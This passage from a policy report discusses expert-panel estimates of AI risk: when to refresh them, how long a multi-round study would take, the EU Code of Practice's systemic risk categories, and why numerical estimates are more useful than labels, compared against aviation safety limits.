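A new model can make a panel's estimates out of date within months. Asking for estimates at several benchmark scores, as SaferAI does, keeps them usable for longer, because the analyst can look up the estimate for a new model's score without calling the panel back. Analysts should hold new interviews, with new seed questions, once a model scores above the range the experts considered or a trial contradicts their estimates. The parties should agree on these triggers in advance.

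The study may be too slow. If its three rounds start a year apart, the last answers arrive after four years. Starting them six months apart saves a year but makes the rounds less independent. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI comes very soon, most research of this kind will finish too late to matter. They still favor doing the research, because preparing unnecessarily would do much less harm than being unprepared. The study's researchers could publish each round's results as it finishes, provided they don't change the rules for the final verdict.

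### Risk estimates under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, it covers four kinds of systemic risk, which SaferAI lists as cyber offense, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign this part of the code agree to model these risks and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution, a score, or a label such as "moderate".

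Labels are easier to defend than numbers because they are harder to prove wrong. SaferAI makes this point about predictions that a risk will rise "significantly". If a company instead predicts that losses will grow tenfold and they barely change, its model clearly needs review. A regulator given a numerical estimate could also ask how the same experts did on seed questions and whether an equal-weight average would lead to a different decision.

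Numerical estimates also make it possible to set limits on risk, as aviation regulators do. SaferAI cites the American rule that a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The proposed study could support an estimate that an AI model raises the success rate of a common attack from 25% to 35%, but it couldn't show that experts can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. A limit as strict as aviation's would therefore need other evidence.
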